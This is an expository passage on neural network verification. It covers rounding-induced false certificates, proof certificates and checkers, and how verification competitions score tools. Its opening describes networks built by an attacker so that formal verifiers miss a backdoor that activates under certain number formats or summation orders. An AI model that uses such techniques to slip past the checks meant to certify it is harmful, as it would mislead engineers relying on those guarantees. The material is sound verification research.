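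*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this precaution isn't enough for the deployed network. The researchers added components to a digit classifier that respond to the number format or the order of addition and make the classifier give wrong answers in some computing environments. One of the resulting networks classified 98.11 percent of test digits correctly in float64 but 0.11 percent in float32. Another classified 0.11 percent correctly when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11 percent when it handled ten at a time.

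None of the eight verifiers tested on these networks reliably detected the backdoor that reacts to the number format. All eight detected the easiest of three backdoors that react to the order of addition, and four detected the second. None reliably detected the third, but this failure is less serious because that backdoor never became active in any of the eight environments tested.

An attacker has to design such a network, and nothing in the experiment suggests that training produces one by accident. This matters most to someone verifying a network that a stranger supplied.

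The paper also proves that interval arithmetic bounds the output of the running program, provided that it uses the same number format as the program and adds in the same order. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the guarantee fails. Redoing the verification in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because that verifies the exact network and not the deployed one. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, may be easier to verify because its rounding errors have known limits.

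### Allowing for rounding in the certificate

Murray asked whether a very cautious certifier might be safe from rounding anyway. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. If the output clears the decision threshold by more than L × ε, moving the input by ε cannot change the class.

For the small network and Euclidean distance, L is √2. At (1, 0), N is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.25 by 0.25, so the method certifies every ε below 0.25/√2, or about 0.18. The true radius is about 0.53. One might expect the gap between the two to absorb any rounding errors.

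The answer doesn't always hold for the deployed network. The certifier that Murray tested calculates in exact fractions and has a formal proof that it is correct for networks that also calculate exactly. Murray still found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers running in float32, and stopped searching at that number. These involved changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice. For ordinary test images and the usual values of ε, a search found no false certificates.

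Murray then altered the weights in a way that magnifies rounding errors but leaves the exact network almost unchanged. The altered digit classifier was right on 98.33 percent of test images, compared with 98.40 percent for the original, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, a search found another image within ε that the float32 program classified differently. For an altered classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the search found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent of those issued, and it may have missed others.

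The certifier could not have detected the problem, because it does not check how the network rounds. Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the output at any input within ε, and to require a margin larger than L × ε plus that amount. Raising L instead would not work, because no Lipschitz constant describes the float32 program. Rounding can separate two outputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are.

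The new method rejects all the false certificates that Murray found, but it also rejects some valid ones. It takes a few thousandths of a second per image. The table gives the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and the method certifies.

| Network | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for float32 rounding | Same, with measurements from a float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
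| Handwritten digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

An older tool, ERAN, also has an analysis that accounts for float32 rounding, but it certified at most 0.02 percent of the images on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison. Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit formats, which save memory and time.

### Verifying the code

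One can also verify the program itself instead of adding an allowance for rounding. A software verifier reads the C code, including its number formats and the order of its operations, and looks for an input that makes the program break a stated condition. The verifier has to account for every rounding step.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well this works. The researchers wrote 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and gave each of eight software verifiers up to 15 minutes per program. They knew the right answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every float32 value in the allowed range.

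On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no answer for the rest. CBMC had the most right answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC had 162 right answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo reported that ten unsafe programs were safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than reporting a violation that doesn't exist.

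Network size was a serious obstacle. The average success rate was 42 percent for single layers but only 3 percent for a group of control networks with a few hundred units, which came from the neural network verification competition. Functions such as tanh were also a problem because the C language doesn't specify exactly what they return, so a verifier needs the code of the particular library the program will use.

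Most of these results are for the tools' 2024 versions, and later versions have not improved steadily. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 right answers and no wrong ones.

The same work gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters for networks not designed to mislead a verifier. The researchers translated competition queries into C, including 208 for which competition tools had found counterexamples. For two of these 208, none of the reported counterexamples still violated the property when the C program ran.

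### Certificates and Farkas's lemma

The best way to confirm a counterexample is to run the version of the network that engineers will deploy on it. When a verifier reports that a property holds, running a single input can't confirm the answer, so anyone who doesn't want to trust the verifier needs a proof.

Suppose a verifier looks for an input with N ≥ 0.6 and splits the query on the sign of z. Write r for the output of the second unit, so that r = ReLU(z − 0.5). If z ≥ 0, the first unit returns z, and a violation must satisfy both of these inequalities:

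- z − r ≥ 0.6
- r ≥ z − 0.5.

Adding them gives z ≥ z + 0.1, or 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false, so the branch contains no violation. If z ≤ 0, the first unit returns 0, and a violation would need −r ≥ 0.6 and r ≥ 0. These add up to 0 ≥ 0.6, which is also false.

The certificate for each branch is the list of numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them, here 1 and 1. *Farkas's lemma* guarantees that if a finite set of linear inequalities, all written with ≥, has no solution, then some list of nonnegative multipliers makes them add up to 0 ≥ c for a positive number c. Solvers based on the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming, can produce the multipliers as they work.

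The complete proof is a tree that records each split and has a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A checker confirms that the splits cover all the cases, that the inequalities come from the network and the query, and that the multipliers give a contradiction. It doesn't have to search for good bounds or choose where to split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

Real proofs also contain steps that linear arithmetic can't justify, such as inferring that a ReLU unit's input is at most 5 because its output is at most 5. The checker has a short list of permitted rules for such steps. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds a record of which on/off choices a contradiction depends on, so the verifier can rule out the same combination elsewhere.

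A certificate proves exactly the claim it was made for, which may differ slightly from the one the user wanted. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example in which a violation means that a margin m is below 0. The certificate is valid, but it only rules out m ≤ −1/12, so by itself it does not exclude a violation such as m = −1/20. Other bounds in the example show that m is never negative. The certificate that rules out N ≥ 0.6 proves slightly more than the property N ≤ 0.6 requires, because it also excludes an output of exactly 0.6.

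### What proofs and checkers cost

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou found 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries unsatisfiable, and its proofs ended in more than 1.46 million branches. The checker rejected 77 of those branches, from 16 queries. A more precise solver showed that none of the 77 contained a violation, so Marabou's answers were right, but rounding had probably invalidated parts of its proofs.

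Producing the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. Memory was a bigger problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that ACAS Xu proofs contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and that Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

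Many of those lists justify intermediate results that the final contradictions don't depend on. Tracing which results each contradiction depended on, and deleting the others along the way, shortened the average proof by 80 percent. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 9. Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any query, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

A checker can have bugs too, and Marabou's original one used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The paper proves that the checker applies Farkas's lemma correctly and that its rules for ReLU units are valid, but leaves a proof of the whole checker for later. On 90 queries about a robot's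 navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original.

Proving the verifier correct would make the checker unnecessary, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such a proof as "close to infeasible" for a mature tool. Separating an untrusted prover from a trusted checker also makes it reasonable to use proofs written by AI. Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) studies language models that write software along with proofs of its correctness, which Lean checks. Claude's 2026 proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean runs to about 13 million lines, and Anthropic reports that two independent checkers were used on it.

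### What still has to be trusted

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that could make its conclusion false without causing the check to fail. For a Marabou proof, it includes the checker, the compiler that builds it, the computer that runs it, and the code that turns the network file into equations. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it started recording a proof, so checking the proofs would not reveal mistakes in that step.

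The trusted base also includes the assumption of exact arithmetic. Both contradictions for the small network are about real numbers, so they prove that the exact network never reaches 0.6. A float32 program needs a separate argument about rounding. Even a perfect checker with exact arithmetic would have accepted proofs about the exact versions of the networks that Murray altered.

*TorchLean* (2026) tries to shrink the trusted base by defining the network once, inside Lean. The same definition serves both to run the network and to calculate bounds, so nobody has to trust a translation between the two. The checker repeats the bound calculation and accepts a certificate only if the results match.

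Murray's own formal proof covers only part of the system. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms. A separate Python program certified the images, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. AI tools helped to write both the proof and the program. Murray checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems by hand, because Rocq can check that a proof is valid but not that the theorem means what its author intended.

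The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Some hardware combines several operations and rounds once, which can give a different result. Anyone who relies on the certificates has to make sure that the deployed program follows the assumed rules.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Even if the arithmetic matches and every checker accepts the proof, the property may have little to do with safety. Suppose the small network controls a brake, z measures how close an obstacle is, and N is the braking force. The property N ≤ 0.6 prevents the brake from locking, but a network that always outputs 0 also satisfies it and never brakes. To rule out that network, someone has to think of a second property that the small network satisfies, such as N ≥ 0.4 whenever z ≥ 0.5.

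Robustness has the same weakness. A classifier that gives every image the same label is robust at every image, for every ε, so robustness is valuable only together with evidence that the network is usually right. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) names the limited scope of robustness as one of the two main drawbacks of verifying it, alongside poor scaling to large networks. Many harmless changes to a photograph lie far outside any small ball around it. For example, moving a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe's width turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet a person would see the same stripes.

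A mistake in the query file can make a property trivially true. Suppose someone swaps the limits on an input and writes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 0. No input satisfies both, so the verifier correctly returns UNSAT for any network. The certificate is also valid, but it doesn't use the network's weights, since adding x1 ≥ 1 and −x1 ≥ 0 is enough to get the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

The user can easily catch this mistake by removing the condition on the output and having the verifier search for any allowed input. If the answer is still UNSAT, the conditions on the inputs contradict each other. This check doesn't catch mistakes that leave some inputs allowed. For example, if the query gives a distance in metres and the network expects feet, the proof will be correct, but for different encounters from the ones the engineer had in mind.

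## How verification methods are evaluated

A certificate can settle whether one answer is right. Someone choosing a verifier also needs to know how well it is likely to perform on new queries, so researchers run verifiers on large sets of queries and compare the results. The main comparison is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020.

### Five measures

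The simplest measure is the number of queries a verifier decides within a time limit. A complete verifier can still score poorly. PyRAT's developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks, given enough time, but it decided only 77 of 220 queries on one of the harder benchmarks of the 2025 competition.

The count also doesn't show why a verifier failed. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers, at their default settings, on 79 image classifiers. One, nnenum, decided 76 of 2,500 queries about classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. It ran out of memory on 1,024, with a limit of 3 gigabytes, and stopped with another error on the remaining 1,400. More memory might not have helped much. On a set of digit classifiers, ten times the memory raised nnenum's total only from 1,754 to 1,833 of 2,500, because it now ran out of time on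 most of the queries where it had run out of memory.

Average running time depends heavily on how researchers count timeouts. Suppose a verifier decides 90 queries in one second each and times out on 10. If each timeout counts as the full time limit, the average is about 361 seconds with a one-hour limit and about 7 seconds with a one-minute limit. Excluding the timeouts gives an average of one second, so a verifier that times out on hard queries can appear faster than one that solves them.

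Researchers often compare incomplete methods by how tight their bounds are. For the small network, the triangle relaxation's bound of 0.75 proves N ≤ 0.8 and the interval bound of 1 doesn't, but neither proves N ≤ 0.6. A loose bound that takes a millisecond to compute may be more useful than a tight one that takes a minute, because in that minute the verifier could split the query into thousands of parts and bound each one.

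*Verified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. It depends on the verifier as well as the network. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack finds counterexamples for 20 of those. The network is then correct and robust on at most 70 images. If one verifier proves robustness for 55 of them and another for 68, the network's verified accuracy is 55 percent with the first verifier and 68 percent with the second. A different network may also score higher only because it is easier to verify, which some training methods aim for.

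The number of wrong answers matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to measure, because somebody has to know the right answers.

### How the competition works

Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related queries with a time limit for each. The limits are supposed to add up to at most six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu queries therefore get 116 seconds each, although some originally took days.

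Every network comes as an ONNX file and every property as a VNN-LIB file. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so tools differed in what they accepted. It also could not express some properties, and some benchmark designers worked around this by changing the network. One benchmark needed a condition linking the network's outputs to its inputs, so its designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. For a benchmark about power grids, the designers built the sines and cosines in the constraints into the network.

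Version 2.0 of the language, announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, has a formal grammar and can describe properties of several networks at once. Ladner and colleagues report that all main-track benchmarks in the 2026 contest were available in the new format, and that four other benchmarks were available only in that format.

The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form the extended track.

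Teams choose their tools' settings before the organizers publish the final queries. The *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) lists May 8 as the deadline for new benchmarks and June 30 as the date for final scripts, so teams had several weeks to tune their tools to the benchmarks. To make it harder to tune a tool to individual queries, VNN-COMP asks benchmark designers for a program that generates queries from a random seed. A few benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, use fixed queries.

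The organizers run every tool on rented Amazon computers of roughly equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the same type of GPU machine. The organizers also measure how long each tool takes to start and allow for it in the time limits. In 2025, startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV.

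A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organizers run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reported.

### Scoring three invented tools

A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 points for each wrong one. An "unknown", an error or a timeout gets 0 points. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, except that a tool with a negative total scores 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

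Here is how the rule works for three invented tools, with one benchmark of 100 queries and another of 10.

| Tool | Large benchmark | Points | Score | Small benchmark | Points | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 right, 0 wrong | 600 | 100 | 5 right, 0 wrong | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Birch | 80 right, 2 wrong | 500 | 83.3 | 10 right, 0 wrong | 100 | 100 | 183.3 |
| Cedar | 50 right, 0 wrong | 500 | 83.3 | 9 right, 1 wrong | −60 | 0 | 83.3 |

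Birch wins despite giving two wrong answers because both benchmarks count equally. It gained 50 points over Alder by deciding five more queries on the small benchmark, while its two errors on the large benchmark left it only 16.7 points behind there. An engineer who has to rely on the answers might still prefer Alder, the only tool with no known errors.

The penalty deters guessing only if wrong answers are caught often enough. Suppose a tool answers "holds" whenever it cannot settle a property, and each guess has probability p of being exposed as wrong. A guess loses 150 points if it is exposed and gains 10 otherwise, so the average gain is 10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p points. This is positive if p is below 1/16, as it would be if nobody could find the counterexamples.

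### The 2025 and 2026 results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The table covers the regular track, which had 2,699 queries and a maximum score of 1,600.

| Tool | Queries decided | Score, strict check | Score, tolerant check | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, tolerant |
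|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The first column gives the number of answers that earned points under the strict check, which determined the official rankings. This check accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organizers run it. The tolerant check also accepts a counterexample that falls short of violating the property by up to a millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. More answers count as wrong under the tolerant check because the extra counterexamples expose more false proofs.

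The choice of check reversed the ranking of NNV and α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Under the strict check, NNV came first with proofs for 190 of the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. Since 190 and 29 add up to more than 200, the two tools must have given contradictory answers on at least 19 queries, yet both earned points for them. Under the tolerant check, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, so its score fell to 0 and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100. NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain its errors.

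The organizers changed how they check counterexamples for 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output also violates the property exactly, the tool that reported it gets full points and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose nothing.

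This prevents a near miss from discrediting a correct proof, but two tools can still earn points for contradictory answers. The small network satisfies the property N ≤ 0.5, and its output on the input (1, 0) is exactly 0.5. A tool that offered this input as a counterexample would get 10 points, as would a tool that proved the property.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, credit α,β-CROWN with every title from 2021 to 2025, so this was its sixth in a row. Vibecheck was new. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The 2026 contest was also larger, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Its time limits added up to 147.5 hours, or less than two and a half minutes per query on average.

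### When nobody knows the right answer

If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the organizers can run the network on the counterexample to see which is right. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, any reported proof counts as correct, even if only one tool reported it.

On a 2025 object detection benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 71 of the 72 queries and α,β-CROWN for 61. No tool reported a counterexample, so NNV came first. Its extra proofs may well be right, but the competition had no way to check them, and 19 proofs that NNV had just reported about CIFAR-100 classifiers had failed the tolerant check.

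One way to test a verifier is to give it queries with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team did this with SoundnessBench, in which every query has a counterexample, so any reported proof must be false. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 queries. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported proofs for another 12, and CORA found none and reported 18 proofs.

These 30 false proofs came from the tools that finished second and fourth overall, and both would have lost their entire scores on the benchmark if the errors had counted. The strict check exposed none of them. The counterexamples other tools had submitted fell short of a violation by up to a millionth when the organizers ran them. The designers consider such a proof a likely sign of a bug, but rounding could also be the cause, so these results don't show that either tool would miss a large violation.

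SoundnessBench contains no true properties, so it can't test whether a verifier can prove them. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes true properties. Its designer encoded 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks, so the right answer to every query was known in advance. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only nine proofs. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave 33 wrong answers.

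A more general solution would be to require a certificate for every proof. Kaulen and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Whether leading verifiers complement one another

A ranking doesn't show whether the second-best tool can decide queries that the best one can't. König measured this in two ways. A verifier's *marginal contribution* is the number of queries that no other verifier in the set decides:

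MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s counts the queries that at least one verifier in a set decides, and V is the set of all the verifiers.

Suppose methods A and B decide the same four queries, and C decides a single query that they can't. The marginal contributions are 0 for A and B and 1 for C. This makes A and B look worthless, although removing both would leave four of the five queries undecided.

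The *Shapley value* avoids this problem by averaging a verifier's contribution over every order in which the verifiers could join the set. For counts of decided queries, this is the same as splitting one point per query equally among the verifiers that decide it. A and B get 2 points each, and C gets 1.

The table shows König's results for three verifiers that use GPUs, on 2,500 queries about digit classifiers and 2,500 about CIFAR-10 classifiers. All the networks use ReLU.

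| Verifier | Digits: decided | Decided by no other | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: decided | Decided by no other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

α,β-CROWN decided the most queries about digits, but the other two together covered every one of them. BaDNB was far ahead on CIFAR-10. Combining verifiers can also help when the total computing time stays the same. Two verifiers that run on ordinary processors, Neurify and VeriNet, decided 963 CIFAR-10 queries with half an hour each per query. Neurify alone decided 915 with a full hour.

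König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another. Some of this complementarity is due to software compatibility. On the digit classifiers, all 1,312 of BaDNB's failures were errors rather than timeouts, and only two of α,β-CROWN's 253 failures were timeouts. A false proof that no other tool reports would also raise a verifier's marginal contribution.

Competition results support the conclusion much less, at least for the best tools. König applied the same analysis to the 2022 competition and found that, among the three GPU tools, α,β-CROWN alone decided 105 queries and neither of the others alone decided any. On convolutional networks, Marabou, which doesn't use a GPU, alone decided 36 queries, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. König attributes the difference from the main study mostly to the main study's larger and more varied set of networks. Competition developers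 also tuned their tools' settings for each benchmark.

The 2025 results support the same conclusion as those from 2022. Under the tolerant check, α,β-CROWN had the best score or tied for it on all 16 regular benchmarks. It left 124 of the 2,699 queries undecided, so all the other tools together could have decided at most another 4.6 percent of the queries. Other tools could have helped more in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 queries about vision transformers undecided.

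### Networks used as controllers

VNN-COMP mostly tests networks that run once per input. A separate annual event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that repeatedly control a physical system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on 12 benchmarks.

In one benchmark, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead suddenly slows down. The network makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. A verification tool has to prove this for a range of starting positions and speeds, so it must track a set of possible states through 50 decisions and the motion between them. Any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to the next.

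A proof covers only those five seconds. Other benchmarks require the system to reach a target within a time limit. For example, a controller must bring a simple model of a car close to a given position, heading and speed within ten seconds.

The organizers say they aren't trying to rank the tools. They acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them, and the tools don't always solve quite the same problem. Immrax, for example, can't model a controller that holds its decision for 0.1 seconds, so it analyses one that reacts continuously. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), each team submits its tool in a container with all the software it needs, so the organizers can run every tool on the same hardware.

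### How the choice of benchmarks affects rankings

In 2025 NNV finished above nnenum, although nnenum decided 495 more queries. One reason is that a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 of the 2,699 queries greatly raised nnenum's total but counted for no more in the score than a benchmark with 12 queries. nnenum also entered only 11 of the 16 benchmarks and scored nothing for the other five. It averaged 67 on the benchmarks it entered, compared with 53 for NNV.

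Competing teams propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose at least seven of the 25 in 2025, including SoundnessBench. For some of these, the team removed the queries that its simplest method could prove. This makes a benchmark harder for that method in particular. A different method might easily prove some of the remaining queries and fail on some of those removed.

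Even the way a network is written can affect the results. The ReluSplitter benchmark, the one on which PyRAT decided 77 of 220 queries, includes networks rewritten to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. For example, suppose a ReLU unit receives an input t that always lies between 0 and 1. The unit is always on, so a verifier never has to split on it. But its output is also equal to

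ReLU(t − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − t) + 0.5,

which uses two units that can each be on or off. The new network gives the same output for every allowed input, but a verifier may now have to split on both units.

How verifiers compare also depends on the size of the allowed changes. On digit classifiers, König found that Marabou performed much worse than most other verifiers that don't use GPUs when the changes were small, but matched or beat some of them when the changes were large.

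Time limits and hardware costs can also change how verifiers rank. In König's price comparison, the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the ordinary one, so König cut the GPU verifiers' limit from an hour to about 77 seconds per query. The GPU verifiers still usually performed best at equal cost. But on digit classifiers with tanh units, VeriNet decided 556 of 600 queries without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN decided 319.

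The 2026 contest included SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. SuperSimple never splits a query, yet it came ninth of 13, ahead of nnenum, which is complete for ReLU networks.

Comparing scores from different years is risky because each score depends on which other tools entered. Counts of decided queries are better for this, but a benchmark's randomly generated queries may be easier in one year than in another.

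### Scores, decidability and new networks

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a class of queries is decidable. SobolBox got a perfect score on two of the 2025 benchmarks, with 74 reported proofs and 18 counterexamples, but it isn't a decision procedure for any interesting class. Verification of ReLU networks with linear properties is decidable, no matter how many queries PyRAT leaves unresolved after a few minutes. Even a perfect result on all 3,618 queries from 2026 would show nothing new about decidability, because any finite set of queries is decidable.

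An engineer has to run a verifier on a new network to learn whether a safety property holds, and can't tell this from the verifier's benchmark score. In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided 95 percent of the regular queries, but its success rate on individual benchmarks ranged from 64.5 to 100 percent. The benchmarks also weren't chosen as a random sample of the networks that engineers use, so the 95 percent figure can't be taken as the chance of deciding a query about another network. Even if the verifier were certain to reach an answer, the answer could be that the property fails.
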